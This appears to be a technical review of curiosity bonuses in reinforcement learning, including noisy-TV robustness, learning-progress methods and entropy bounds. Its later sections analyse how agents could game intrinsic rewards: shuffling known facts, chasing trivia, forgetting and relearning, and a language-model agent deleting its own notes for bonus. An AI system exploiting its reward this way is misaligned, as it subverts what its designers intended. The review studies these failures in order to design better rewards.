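They added the method to an existing curiosity algorithm, BYOL-Explore, and tested it in a grid world with several types of noise and on difficult Atari games with "sticky actions", where the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action. It improved on BYOL-Explore in the games and gave the best results then known for exploring Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions, without doing worse in the ordinary version. But as Mavor-Parker and colleagues note, sticky actions add the same randomness whatever the agent does, so an agent can't trap itself with them. The Atari results therefore show that the method copes with background noise, but not that it resists noise the agent can produce at will, such as a television with a remote control.

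### Learning Progress Monitoring

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) rewards learning progress, which in principle is zero for noise but is hard to measure. The obvious method is to score the model on a transition, train on it and score it again. On random samples, this gives false progress, just as a model trained on one coin flip appears to improve when it is rescored on that same flip.

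Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), works with two networks:

1. The world model predicts the next observation, and the system records the logarithm of its error before training on that observation.
2. An error model learns from these records how large an error the previous version of the world model would be expected to make in a given situation.
3. The bonus is the error model's estimate minus the current world model's actual error.

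Both errors come from observations the world model had not yet trained on, which avoids false progress. For a fair coin, the expected and actual errors are the same, so the bonus is zero.

Hou and colleagues describe the bonus as a monotone indicator of information gain, but their theorem proves only that the bonus is at least a constant times the information gain, and that one is zero exactly when the other is. A bonus can satisfy both conditions and still be larger for the less informative of two experiences. The theorem also assumes bell-curve noise of constant width, and they say the analysis is difficult without that assumption. A television violates the assumption of constant width because the noise is there only when the television is on. The case for LPM therefore rests mainly on experiments.

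On the same digit pairs that Mavor-Parker and colleagues used, LPM's bonus fell to zero for both predictable and random pairs after about 150 training steps. AMA's bonus took about 400 steps, and until then it was higher for random pairs, so an agent would have preferred them. EDT, which rewards observations unlike earlier ones in the same episode, gave random pairs a higher bonus throughout training.

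The next test was a three-room maze in MiniWorld with 2,176 reachable states, where agents trained on the bonus alone. It had three versions: no noise, a wall of flickering pixels, and an idle action that replaced the view with a random photograph. LPM did best in both noisy versions, visiting 1,434 states with the flickering wall and 1,340 with the photographs. Without noise, EDT did best with 1,276 states. LPM's reported average of 1,347.6 across the three versions implies that it reached about 1,269 there. On average, LPM had a modest lead of about 95 states over the second-best method.

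Hou and colleagues also tested agents on a version of MountainCar, in which the agent must drive a car out of a valley. They divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and measured the percentage of bins each agent reached. In the noisy version, the agent could use an extra control that froze the car and returned random observations.

| Method | No noise | Noise on demand |
|---|---|---|
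| LPM | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| Ensemble | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| EDT | 82.2 | 53.5 |
| RND | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| AMA | 33.0 | 13.2 |
| ICM | 90.9 | 12.8 |

LPM lost the least to noise, but it led the ensemble by only 6 points, and its results varied by about 15 points across five runs. Without noise, three methods in the table covered more than LPM. If it is unclear whether an agent's world contains a television, the ensemble would therefore do about as well as LPM, though it needs more computation.

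The largest test used several Atari games, each in its original form and in a version where added idle actions triggered random photographs. LPM had the best score in four of the six combinations of game and version. The noise lowered its score by 3.9% in Space Invaders and by 4.7% in Up'n Down. The method that did best in the original Space Invaders lost its entire score when the noise was added. In Montezuma's Revenge, LPM began to score within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for RND. LPM's bonus had been fading, then rose sharply when the agent reached a new area.

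### Curiosity-Critic

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) starts instead from the world model's total improvement across all the transitions it has visited. Calculating this at every step would be far too slow, but the sum simplifies if future rewards count as much as present ones. The intermediate errors cancel, leaving for each visit the model's error at the time minus its error at the end of training. That final error is the noise floor, which the model will never get rid of.

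A second network, the critic, learns to predict this floor from the errors the world model makes just after each update. The bonus is the error before the update minus the critic's estimate, with negative values set to zero. AMA also subtracts a learned estimate of noise, but Bhaskara and Wang do not compare the two methods.

Their environment is a 30 by 30 grid. Each of the 450 cells in the left half always shows the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and neighbouring patterns are shifted copies of one another. Each cell in the right half shows 200 new random pixels on every visit. The agent starts on the noisy side of the boundary and moves one cell at a time for 35,000 steps. The best guess for a random pixel is 0.5, so the noise floor in the right half is √200 × 0.5 ≈ 7.07.

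The reported score is the world model's average error on the 450 predictable cells, so lower is better. It does not measure task reward or how much of the grid the agent explored. A model that had learned nothing and guessed 0.5 for every pixel would score 7.07. These are averages over five runs, with the share of steps that the agent spent in the predictable half late in training:

| Bonus | Error on predictable cells | Late steps in that half |
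|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-Critic, given the true noise floor | 1.74 | 95% |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 | 71% |
| RND on the agent's position | 2.22 | 53% |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 | 43% |
| Learning progress on one sample | 2.94 | 32% |
| Visit counts | 5.59 | 59% |
| RND on the pixels | 6.84 | 1% |
| Prediction error | 7.11 | 0% |

The two RND rows use the same method with different inputs. When RND received the agent's position, it worked much like a visit-count bonus, which fades at every cell. When it received the pixels, it drew the agent to the noise almost as strongly as plain prediction error did. Designers can therefore protect RND by giving it inputs without noise, but only if they know where the noise is.

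The one-sample version of learning progress did worse than moving at random, as expected given the false progress described above. Curiosity-Critic has some of the same weakness, because its critic also trains on errors measured just after an update and so should estimate the error floor slightly too low. The effect was small in this grid, and the critic's estimate for the noisy cells came within 5% of the true value after 400 steps.

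The agent visited the predictable half more often than the random agent did, yet it ended with more than twice the error. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to time wasted on noisy cells, but something else must have contributed. It may have been the order in which the agent visited the cells, because the world model trains on one observation at a time and can lose what it learned earlier.

Curiosity-Critic's error was 21% lower than the random agent's. Even an agent that knew the true noise floor improved on random movement by only 26%, so this grid leaves little room to distinguish good methods from adequate ones. Bhaskara and Wang acknowledge that random movement is a strong baseline there because nothing blocks the way to the predictable half. The noise is also unusually easy to identify because every noisy cell has the same noise floor, all of them lie in the same columns, and the critic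 receives the column number as an input.

Bhaskara and Wang argue that the method corrects its own mistakes. If the critic puts the floor too low, the agent keeps returning, and each visit gives the critic more data. But if the critic puts the floor too high for something learnable, the mistake isn't corrected this way, because the bonus is zero and the agent has no reason to go back.

### Is the noisy TV problem solved?

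Several methods now resist the particular televisions that researchers have built for them. That is real progress on the experiments of 2018, but the tests differ in what they show:

| Method | Noise triggered by the agent | Largest test with noise |
|---|---|---|
| ICM | Fails, since its filter assumes noise the agent does not affect | Atari |
| RND | Fails when the noise is varied | Atari |
| Ensemble | Works in small worlds, fails in Mario | Atari |
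| VIME | Not in these tests | None of these |
| AMA | Works in its designers' tests, but not in MountainCar | Atari |
| Hindsight | Grid world only | Atari with sticky actions |
| LPM | Works in MiniWorld, MountainCar and Atari | Atari |
| Curiosity-Critic | Untested, since its noise depends only on the cell | 30 by 30 grid |

Of these methods, only ICM assumes by design that the noise is independent of the agent's actions. The others are limited by missing evidence or by their approximations. For example, Curiosity-Critic's formula allows for noise that depends on an action, but nobody has yet tested the method with an agent that can trigger noise using a remote control.

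Hou and colleagues say that methods based on estimating uncertainty eventually escape the television, but waste many samples first. Their digit experiment supports this for AMA, though the difference between 400 steps and 150 is small in absolute terms. The delay depends on how varied the noise is and how quickly the networks train, so a result with ten pictures is little evidence of how long the delay would be with a screen of random pixels. Any method that learns what is noisy has to watch the noise for a while first, so it can't escape immediately.

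Each method did best in tests run by its own designers, which is another reason for caution. The television had almost no effect on AMA in the experiments of Mavor-Parker and colleagues, but in Hou and colleagues' MountainCar experiments AMA lost 60% of its coverage and finished close to the bottom. It may have needed different settings, given how much λ mattered in MiniGrid. These papers report no comparison of LPM with Curiosity-Critic and no independent test of either.

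The noise in most of these tests is also easy to recognise, because it consists of random pixels or photographs unrelated to the rest of the world. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest a more realistic case, in which a warehouse robot watches another robot whose goal it doesn't understand. The watching robot may be unable to predict the other's movements even though they aren't random.

LPM and Curiosity-Critic may have an advantage here, because they compare the model with what it can achieve. Bhaskara and Wang note that their noise floor includes any error the network is too small to remove. Such a bonus would fade for the toppled blocks of the previous section as well as for the television. But a pattern that is very slow to learn looks the same as noise. If the first thousand observations of the other robot bring no improvement, both methods give almost no reward for the next one, even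 if the pattern would have become clear after ten thousand. Both also reward the agent again if the model's error rises and then falls, which the agent could cause by losing knowledge.

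## Useless detail, and hiding facts to rediscover them

Even with a perfect noise filter, an agent rewarded for exactly its information gain could collect a large bonus without learning anything worth knowing. It could learn an endless supply of useless facts, or scramble something it already knew and look at it again.

### The entropy limit

Let θ be a fixed unknown with a finite number of possible values, and let H₀ be the entropy of the agent's initial beliefs about it. The expected information gain from an observation is the expected fall in this entropy. If Hₜ is the average entropy that remains after t observations, the expected gain from observation t is Hₜ₋₁ − Hₜ, and the intermediate terms cancel in the sum:

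total expected gain = (H₀ − H₁) + (H₁ − H₂) + … + (Hₙ₋₁ − Hₙ) = H₀ − Hₙ

Entropy can't fall below zero here, so the total gain can't exceed H₀. An agent trying to learn which way up a hidden coin lies can expect to gain at most 1 bit, however often it looks. Choosing better actions only lets it gain that information sooner.

This limit applies to the average over the agent's own beliefs, so a single run can exceed it. If the agent gives a hypothesis a probability of 1/1000 and the rest to a single alternative, its initial entropy is only about 0.011 bits. But an observation that proves the unlikely hypothesis true yields about 10 bits. Gains this large are rare if the initial beliefs are accurate, but may be common if they are not.

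A continuous unknown has no such ceiling, because specifying it exactly would take infinitely many bits. For the coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, the total expected gain after n flips is close to ½ log₂ n − 0.6 bits once n is large. That is about 2.7 bits after a hundred flips, 6.0 after ten thousand and 9.4 after a million, so each hundredfold increase in data adds only about 3.3 bits.

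### Endless learnable trivia

The most information an agent can expect to gain from several independent unknowns is the sum of their entropies, so a world with enough small facts can keep an agent busy for as long as it runs. Suppose a wall has 500 scratches, each equally likely to slope left or right, and the agent can inspect one per step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the return is (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) / 0.01, or about 99.3 bits, compared with 100 bits for an infinitely long wall. With γ = 0.999, a wall would need about 5,000 scratches to give the same fraction of the infinite wall's return.

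No noise filter removes the bonus for learning useless details, because the agent can reduce its uncertainty about them. If a television plays a fixed recording of static, each frame looks exactly like live static the first time, but the agent can learn the recording and predict it on the second viewing. A perfect information-gain bonus would reward the agent once for learning the whole recording. The bonus doesn't depend on how useful a fact is. A sign showing which of two doors leads to the exit carries 1 bit, while a random 20-digit serial number stamped on the door frame carries about 66.

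Some researchers in robotics and control have modified their bonuses for this reason. *Active Noise Floor Estimation for Reliability-Optimal POMDPs* (2026) notes that information gain does not distinguish uncertainty that matters for choosing actions from other uncertainty. Its method probes an unknown noise level only when knowing that level should affect a reliability guarantee, while its entropy-based baseline probes whenever uncertainty about the level is large. *Task-Directed Exploration in Continuous POMDPs for Robotic Manipulation of Articulated Objects* (2022) adds a measure of task-relevant uncertainty to the reward, where earlier methods used the entropy of all the agent's beliefs. Both methods need a task to define relevance, and an agent trained on curiosity alone doesn't have one.

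The noise experiments described so far provide little evidence about this problem. In the Curiosity-Critic grid, learning trivia even counted as success, since the grid's patterns were of no use for anything else. A real agent might also earn less from trivia than the theory suggests. A neural network that learns in small steps barely changes after seeing a serial number once, so a bonus based on its improvement would be small at first, and the agent would need many repeat visits to collect it.

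### Shuffling a known deck

The entropy limit assumes that θ stays fixed, so it fails for facts the agent can change, such as the order of a deck of cards. A thoroughly shuffled deck has 52! equally likely orders, so its entropy is log₂ 52!, or about 225.6 bits. If an agent earns information gain at each observation, it can shuffle a deck whose order it knows, read the new order to collect 225.6 bits, and repeat. If shuffling takes ten steps and reading takes 51, since the last card is known by elimination, the agent earns about 3.7 bits per step indefinitely.

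An agent with a perfect memory would gain no reward by covering the deck without shuffling it, because it would still know the order. The shuffle also has to be thorough. A single riffle adds at most 52 bits of uncertainty, because it determines only which half of the cut each position's card comes from. An agent that could follow every card through the shuffle would also gain nothing from reading the deck afterwards.

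Researchers model such cases as partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs, in which the agent sees only part of the current state of the world. It keeps a belief, which gives a probability to each state the world might be in. Lauri, Atanasov and colleagues (2016), in *Myopic Policy Bounds for Information Acquisition POMDPs*, set out how the belief changes at each step:

1. **Predict.** The agent works out how its action may have changed the state, which turns the old belief into a predicted belief.
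2. **Update.** The agent makes an observation and applies Bayes' rule, which turns the predicted belief into a new belief.

For the deck, the prediction step adds all the uncertainty and the update step removes it, so the agent's reward depends on which of these steps the bonus covers.

### Three ways to pay for a coin in a cup

Suppose an agent knows that a coin in a cup shows heads. It shakes the cup, which makes heads and tails equally likely, and then looks. A designer could pay it in three ways:

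- **Divergence at the observation only:** the divergence of the new belief from the predicted belief.
- **Divergence at every change:** the same amount, plus the divergence of the predicted belief from the old one.
- **Signed change in entropy:** the entropy of the old belief minus the entropy of the new one, which can be negative.

The table shows the rewards in bits for a look that is always right and for a look that is right 99% of the time. In the second case, the agent starts each round 99% sure which side of the coin is up.

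| Payment | Perfect look: shake, look, total | 99% look: shake, look, total |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence at the observation only | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0.92, 0.92 |
| Divergence at every change | ∞, 1, ∞ | 2.33, 0.92, 3.25 |
| Signed change in entropy | −1, 1, 0 | −0.92, 0.92, 0 |

Rewarding every change in belief is the worst option, because the agent earns more for losing track of the coin than for finding it again. After a perfect look, the reward for losing track is infinite because the old belief gave tails a probability of zero. Rewarding only the observation is more sensible, but the agent still earns one bit per round. A signed reward subtracts as much for the shake as it adds for the look. For the deck, it subtracts 225.6 bits for the shuffle and adds them back for the reading.

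Divergence at the observation and signed change in entropy agree, on average, about what an observation is worth. They differ only in the prediction step:

signed change = information gain at the observation − entropy added by the action

With a discount factor, the signed payments add up to

H₀ − (1 − γ) · (H₁ + γH₂ + γ²H₃ + …)

where Hₜ is now the entropy after step t, including any that the agent's actions have added. This total is never more than H₀, so the entropy limit applies again, even though the state can change. Starting from a known coin, one round of shaking and looking returns −1 + 0.99 = −0.01 bits, a slight loss. The same cancellation, in a more general form, is what protects potential-based bonuses from loops. *Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows* (2022), which studies how to find the source of a smell, warns that a reward for each detection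 lacks this protection and would make the best policy no longer the fastest search.

Many POMDP researchers reward negative entropy instead, which penalizes the agent for its remaining uncertainty at every step. The discounted total is −(H₁ + γH₂ + …), so over an unlimited horizon it ranks policies exactly as the signed reward for changes in entropy does. But at γ = 0.99 the differences between policies are 100 times as large, which matters when a designer adds the bonus to a task reward.

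Rewarding decreases in uncertainty and penalizing increases also has a drawback. *Maximizing Information Gain in Partially Observable Environments via Prediction Rewards* (Satsangi, Lim and colleagues, 2020) defines information gain this way and trains a system to choose sensors for tracking people in a shopping mall. Without discounting, the total reward depends only on the uncertainty at the beginning and end. A system that ignored a person all day and located them once at closing time would receive as much reward as one that followed them throughout. Using negative entropy as the reward avoids this because it penalizes uncertainty at every step.

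A signed reward can also penalise an agent for learning something important. If the agent is 99% sure that a room is empty and a glimpse of movement lowers this to 50%, its beliefs have moved by 2.33 bits, but its reward is −0.92 bits because its uncertainty has risen. Such losses average out if the agent's beliefs are well calibrated. If they aren't, the agent may learn to avoid looking.

### Laws and current states

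A reward for learning the fixed laws of the environment is much harder to exploit in this way. The agent's actions don't change the laws, so the prediction step doesn't change its beliefs about them. All three rewards in the table are then equal on average, and the entropy limit applies to each. For an agent rewarded only for information gain about the laws, a shuffled deck is like the noisy TV, because reading the cards gives no reward once the agent knows how shuffling works.

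*Learning in embodied action-perception loops through exploration* (2011) uses a reward of this type. It defines information gain as the fall in missing information about how the environment responds to actions, and the total gain can't exceed the amount missing at the start.

Rewards for knowing the current state are safe only when the agent can't change that state. *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies* (2025) covers such a case, in which a system chooses which measurements to take before making a prediction, as a doctor might choose tests for a patient. Because the measurements reveal facts about the patient without changing them, the survey concludes that maximising the return goes together with reducing uncertainty. It notes that this need not be true of POMDPs in general.

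The distinction between laws and states depends on the designers' model. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, notes that fixed unknown laws can be treated as a hidden state that never changes. Treating a changeable state as a law, however, is a mistake. If an agent can bend a coin, and its model treats the bias of each newly bent coin as a new law to learn, it can earn 0.28 bits from the first flip, bend the coin again and repeat. Neural networks easily make this mistake. A world model without a separate memory for the current state may store the order of the deck in its weights, so every shuffle makes the weights wrong and gives it something to learn again. An agent can also create something to relearn by losing knowledge from its own memory, without touching the deck.

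### Has anyone seen an agent do this?

Several researchers have noticed the problem, mostly in theory. Lauri and colleagues describe a robot with n bits of uncertainty about its position. Moving quickly adds m bits, and moving slowly adds fewer. They argue that rewarding information gain favours the fast, risky move, so they use negative uncertainty as the reward instead.

Their arithmetic doesn't support this. They assume that the sensor provides k bits after either move, so by their own definition both moves have an information gain of k and the agent would be indifferent. Their conclusion does hold if the sensor is good enough to leave the same final uncertainty after either move. If the robot starts with 3 bits of uncertainty, the fast move adds 4, the slow move adds 1 and the sensor always leaves 2, then the information gain is 5 bits for the fast move and 2 bits for the slow one. The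 robot earns more for the move that adds more uncertainty. This is only an argument, since they did not test a robot rewarded for information gain.

Wei reaches a similar conclusion about active inference, a framework from neuroscience in which agents choose actions using the sum of a term for preferred outcomes and a term for expected information gain. The information term is the divergence at the observation. Wei proves that this reward is concave in the belief, so an uncertain belief can be worth more than the average of the certain ones it lies between. For the coin, looking earns 1 bit from a 50–50 belief and nothing from a certain one. Betting on the coin has the opposite property, because an agent that wins 1 for a correct guess can expect 1 from a certain belief and only 0.5 from a 50–50 one.

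An agent that gets both rewards might therefore shake the cup before every bet, look, and win anyway. Wei warns that such an agent may be "distracted" by information, and suggests weighting the task reward heavily enough to outweigh the information reward. The paper's main theorem, that the information term brings a simple planner closer to the best policy, assumes this weighting. A reward based on the entropy left after the observation is convex, and Wei expects it to distract the agent less. The paper reports no experiments.

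Another problem with the standard version of active inference is that it plans as if the agent will not update its beliefs on future observations. A plan to look at the same untouched coin three times therefore scores 3 bits, because it counts the same bit three times. The mistake affects only the plan, because the agent does update after its first real look.

The closest experiment is in *How to Explore with Belief* by Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues (2024), who wanted agents to spread their time evenly over all the states of an environment the agents could only partly observe. The agents could not know which states they had visited, so the reward was the entropy of states sampled from their beliefs. An agent that sits still in one of four cells has a true entropy of 0 bits, but if it has no idea which cell it is in, its reward can be close to 2 bits. Zamboni and colleagues call this the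 hallucination problem and point out that the agent has an explicit incentive to make its own beliefs uncertain.

They trained agents in grid worlds of 25 and 36 cells, with observations that were noisy or showed only which room or side of the grid the agent was in. They describe the agents with the plain reward as severely hallucinated in one of the harder settings. Penalizing the entropy of the agents' beliefs reduced the effect, and in every comparison, agents with the penalty learned faster or reached a higher true entropy than those without it. This is good evidence that training can exploit a reward that rises with an agent's own uncertainty. But it doesn't show agents hiding facts to rediscover them, because these agents earned the reward by staying uncertain and had no reason to look afterwards.

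Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, trained agents on information gain about the current state. They warn that such an agent "may cause chaotic events" whose outcomes it only partly understands, because it would gain more information that way than by standing still. In one test, an agent with a limited view could find moving particles and freeze them permanently. In another, it could turn and shoot at approaching monsters. The information-gain agents generally found the moving objects and watched them without interfering. In the monster game, the agent turned until a monster was close, then swung its view back and forth around it.

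These agents left an existing source of uncertainty running rather than creating one, since the particles and monsters moved on their own. It isn't clear that the agents avoided the freeze action to keep earning the bonus, because they may never have had a reason to learn it. The swinging view is also weak evidence that the agent looked away in order to look back, because every action in that game was a turn or a shot and the agent could not stay still.

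A third test comes closer. The agent was in a room with a bouncing box that it could freeze. One agent's reward combined information gain with a bonus for keeping its beliefs similar to its earlier beliefs in the episode. It tended to trap the box against a wall without freezing it, so the box kept bouncing between the wall and the agent. Rhinehart and colleagues suggest that it did this because the remaining movement earned it more information gain, but they did not test this hypothesis, for example by training the same agent with a signed information-gain reward. Each method had only three training runs, and this agent's results varied more than those of the agent that usually froze the box.

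None of these studies shows an agent scrambling something it knew and then observing it again to collect the bonus. This behaviour should be easier to learn than building a source of randomness, because it takes only two steps and the bonus arrives immediately. Researchers could test for it using existing POMDP planners with little extra work. The formulation in *No Compromise in Solution Quality* (2023), for instance, lets the reward depend on any two successive beliefs, so a designer could use any of the three bonuses in the same environment.

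## Forgetting and relearning

A reward for learning the fixed laws of an environment resists the card-shuffling trick, but only if the agent keeps what it has learned. If the world model forgets, its error rises, and the agent can earn a bonus for reducing that error again.

Suppose the error in predicting one room is 1.0 before the agent has seen the room and 0.2 after some practice. The agent's reward is its learning progress, 0.8. If the network then forgets the room, the error returns to 1.0, and the agent receives another 0.8 for practicing until the error is 0.2 again. Its total reward is now 1.6, but its error is no lower than before it forgot. Each further round of forgetting and relearning adds another 0.8.

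Whether the loop pays depends on how the designer counts the loss:

| Bonus | First learning | Each loss | Each relearning | Total after ten losses and relearnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed progress | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Positive progress only | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 8.8 |
| Absolute progress | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 16.8 |

The first row holds only if the bonus measures the loss. Many practical bonuses compare the old and new models only on what the agent has just experienced. If the network forgets a room while the agent is elsewhere, the comparison doesn't include that room, so the bonus doesn't subtract the 0.8. A signed bonus then gives as much reward as one that counts only positive progress.

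Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, rewarded the expected rate of change in the reliability of the model's predictions. This rate is negative when reliability falls, so a drop in reliability should reduce the agent's reward. However, the system used a learned estimate of reliability, so a drop reduced the reward only if the estimate fell too.

Schmidhuber's 2008 framework measures progress more strictly. The agent stores its entire history, and the old and new models both have to predict all of it, so forgetting any part of it lowers the next bonus. But after a million steps, each comparison covers a million observations, and he lists ways of measuring progress with less computation as future work. The framework also allows formulas other than subtraction. One that set negative values to zero would again let the agent earn reward by forgetting and relearning.

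The network can forget the knowledge on its own, or the agent can get rid of it. Some bonuses also reward the loss itself, or reset at fixed times regardless of what the agent still knows.

### Networks that forget unaided

A neural network stores everything it has learned in one set of weights, so training on new data can overwrite old knowledge, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Curious agents are particularly prone to it because their world models train on whatever the agents have visited recently. *Amplifying the Imitation Effect for Reinforcement Learning of UCAV's Mission Execution* (2019) points out that this affects RND, so states the agent visited long ago can look new again.

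Hwang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity*, measured the effect in a 10 by 10 grid where each cell showed its own random pattern. An agent started in the middle and moved at random for a million steps, but could not walk back into the starting cell. With no restarts, the RND bonus for the starting cell rose during training, but with a restart every 200 steps it kept falling because the network saw the cell again each time. When the episodes gradually became longer, the bonus rose again even though every episode still began there. Because the agent moved at random, it was not seeking this increase.

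The same thing happened in the Atari game Jamesbond, where the player moves in one direction and every episode opens on the same screen. RND's bonus for that screen increased over training. Hwang and colleagues explain that as the agent improves, it survives longer, so the network trains on more images of other places before it sees the opening screen again.

This weakens the argument that curious agents avoid death because the restart is familiar, since it stays familiar only until the network forgets it. Hwang and colleagues also recorded a game and calculated the bonus for the moments just before the player died, using RND networks trained for 20, 60 and 100 million frames. The bonus fell between 20 and 60 million frames, but had risen again by 100 million. They interpret a high bonus at these moments as leading the agent towards death. The recording shows that the incentive changed, but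 not that agents died more often.

One experiment tested how much forgetting harms exploration by using visit counts, which allow forgetting to be controlled exactly. The agent received a bonus of 1/√N, and every count N was multiplied by a constant slightly below 1 at each iteration to simulate forgetting. In a MiniGrid maze with several rooms, the agent with ordinary counts reached an average task reward of 0.6 within 10 million steps, while PPO with no bonus could not learn the task. With a factor of 0.9995 the agent did worse, and with 0.999 its reward was almost zero.

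Such a small loss can add up over many iterations. A place with a count of 1,000 has a bonus of about 0.03. Multiplying the count by 0.999 at each iteration reduces it to 1 after about 6,900 iterations without a visit, which restores the full bonus. The agent then has as much reason to return to an old place as to find a new one. Real networks forget some things faster than others, so these numbers don't carry over directly to RND.

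An agent can end up in the forget-and-relearn loop without any foresight, though its behavior would look like deliberate neglect. Suppose an environment has two regions and the network can retain what it has learned about only one at a time. While the agent trains in one region, its error in the other climbs back to 1.0. An agent that goes wherever the bonus is highest will move back and forth and collect 0.8 on each move.

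The remedies are meant to preserve what the network has learned. *Amplifying the Imitation Effect* stores earlier training examples for RND and mixes them into later training. Hwang and colleagues instead save the current curiosity network when its error suddenly jumps, and start a new one. When the agent later sees something similar to the place where the switch happened, the system reloads the saved network. They report less forgetting and better scores than RND in Atari games with varied scenes. This design could bring the bonus back in another way, because each new network starts untrained. If the system fails to recognise a familiar place, it will reward the agent for learning that place again from the beginning.

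### Bonuses that pay for getting worse

Some designers count losses as progress on purpose. Absolute learning progress is the size of the change in an agent's competence, whether it rises or falls. Portelas, Colas and colleagues (2019), in *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments*, used it to choose obstacle courses for a simulated walking robot. For each new course, their method finds the most similar earlier one and calculates

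absolute learning progress = | new reward − old reward |

The paper uses absolute learning progress rather than positive progress because the absolute measure also shows when the robot is losing a skill it had mastered, so the system can send it back to practise. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, who has long used learning progress to model curiosity in robots and people, co-wrote this paper and an earlier one on the same idea.

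In the earlier paper, Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, trained a simulated robot arm on skills such as pushing and stacking cubes. The probability of practising skill i was

p(i) = ε/N + (1 − ε) · |LPᵢ| / Σ|LP|

where N is the number of skills, LP is the recent change in success rate and ε sets how much practice is random. Suppose that ε = 0.2 and that the success rates of four skills have changed by +0.05, +0.05, 0 and −0.30. The skill that is getting worse then receives 65% of the practice. If the formula counted only improvements, it would receive 5%.

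In one run, the arm's success at picking up and placing a cube fell after about 80,000 episodes for no obvious reason. Its measure of progress was the absolute change in success, so the measure rose as performance fell, and the arm practised that skill more. The team could not make the network forget on demand, so they also shifted the arm's perception of one cube by a fixed distance. Arms that used absolute progress to choose skills regained 95% of their earlier performance after 43,000 episodes, while arms that chose skills at random took 78,000.

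*TeachMyAgent* (2021), a benchmark for methods that choose training tasks, provides similar evidence. In one test, the experimenters reset the learner to its untrained state. It recovered quickly with the algorithm of Portelas and colleagues but never recovered with two other methods. Another method, ADR, also did well, so recovery does not require measuring absolute progress.

In these systems, absolute progress only decides which task the robot practises next. The robot's own reward still depends on performing the task, so it gains nothing by failing. The task-chooser responds to recent changes and doesn't plan ahead, so it can't neglect a skill today in order to raise the measure tomorrow. A task-chooser trained to maximise total absolute progress over a long run could learn to do this. If practising either of two skills made the robot forget the other, the task-chooser could alternate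 between them forever and be rewarded for both the declines in performance and the recoveries.

Absolute progress can also stay high when nothing is changing. *Self-Paced Absolute Learning Progress as a Regularized Approach to Curriculum Learning* (2023) warns that a high value need not mean real learning, for example when poor performance improves only slightly. Chance alone can also produce measured progress. *MAGELLAN* (2025), a study of language-model agents that choose their own goals, includes a version that compares average success over the first and last M attempts in a buffer. If the true success rate stays at 50% and M is 100, the two measured rates will differ by about 0.056 on average. Because absolute differences don't cancel over time as signed ones would, a goal that depends on luck keeps appearing to offer some progress.

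An unsigned measure is riskier when the policy maximises it as its reward. *Exploratory State Representation Learning* (2021) trains two exploring policies partly on the squared distance between a network's prediction and that of a copy from k training steps earlier. This part of the reward is the same whether the prediction gets better or worse by a given distance. *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* (2020) describes a similar measure, the absolute change in a network's weights, as an estimate of information gain in some simple models. If a weight moves from 0 to 1 and back to 0, this measure gives a total reward of 2, although the network ends where it began.

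Episodic novelty bonuses, such as EDT and the reachability method of Savinov and colleagues, start each episode with an empty memory of past observations. Suppose an agent visits the same 20 rooms once in every episode and gets 1 for each room that is new in that episode. It still earns 20 in the ten-thousandth episode. With a lifetime count bonus of 1/√N, where N is the total number of visits to a room, it would earn only 0.2 in that episode.

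The designers want this repetition because a lifetime bonus for familiar rooms eventually fades, and the agent may then stop walking through them to reach rooms it hasn't seen. Wiping the memory between episodes keeps the known route rewarding. But it also means that a large bonus doesn't show that the agent has learned anything, and it gives an agent that can end its own episodes a reason to restart once it runs out of new rooms.

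### Forgetting on purpose

An agent could also cause the forgetting directly. It might delete its stored observations, skip updates to its world model, or damage a camera so that its old predictions no longer fit what it sees. To do this, it needs an action that affects its memory or its training data. In most experiments, the agent can only press the game's buttons and cannot reach the program that trains the world model. But every agent influences what its model trains on by choosing where to go, so it could still stay away from a place until the model forgets it.

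Agents built on language models may have more opportunities to forget and relearn. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) point out that such an agent loses what it learned only from its context, the text it can currently read, when that text drops out. They propose a test in which experimenters clear the context and check whether the agent's predictions stay accurate. The predictions should stay accurate if the agent keeps its saved notes, and get worse if the experimenters delete the notes too. An agent that received a learning bonus and could delete its own notes would have a way to forget and relearn for more reward.

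Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, measure progress within the context. Their world model is a sequence model whose weights stay fixed, so new observations can't overwrite what it has learned. The reward for an observation is how much better the model predicts later observations with it in the context than with it hidden. If the agent looks at an unchanging fact twice, the first look is rewarded because it helps predict the second, and the second earns nothing. This protection ends when a new context begins. Starting from scratch is correct in their training, where each episode takes place in a newly drawn environment, but if the environment stayed the same, the agent would be rewarded for the same facts in every new context.

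The agent also needs a long enough horizon. A bonus for positive progress gives no reward for deleting knowledge, only for relearning it afterwards. If the 0.8 comes 1,000 steps after the deletion, its discounted value is about 0.00003 at γ = 0.99 and 0.29 at γ = 0.999. Schmidhuber warns that testing models on the entire history can cause long delays between actions and rewards, which makes it hard to learn which action led to which reward. Such delays would also make deliberate forgetting hard to discover.

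Finally, relearning earns reward only if the system measures progress against the current model. If it rewarded only improvements on the best error so far, returning to 0.2 would earn nothing. Signed progress over the entire history also removes the gain if the comparison includes the damage. Schmidhuber's scheme tests the old model just before training the new one, so if an agent damaged the model between rounds, the old model would score worse and the repair would count as progress.

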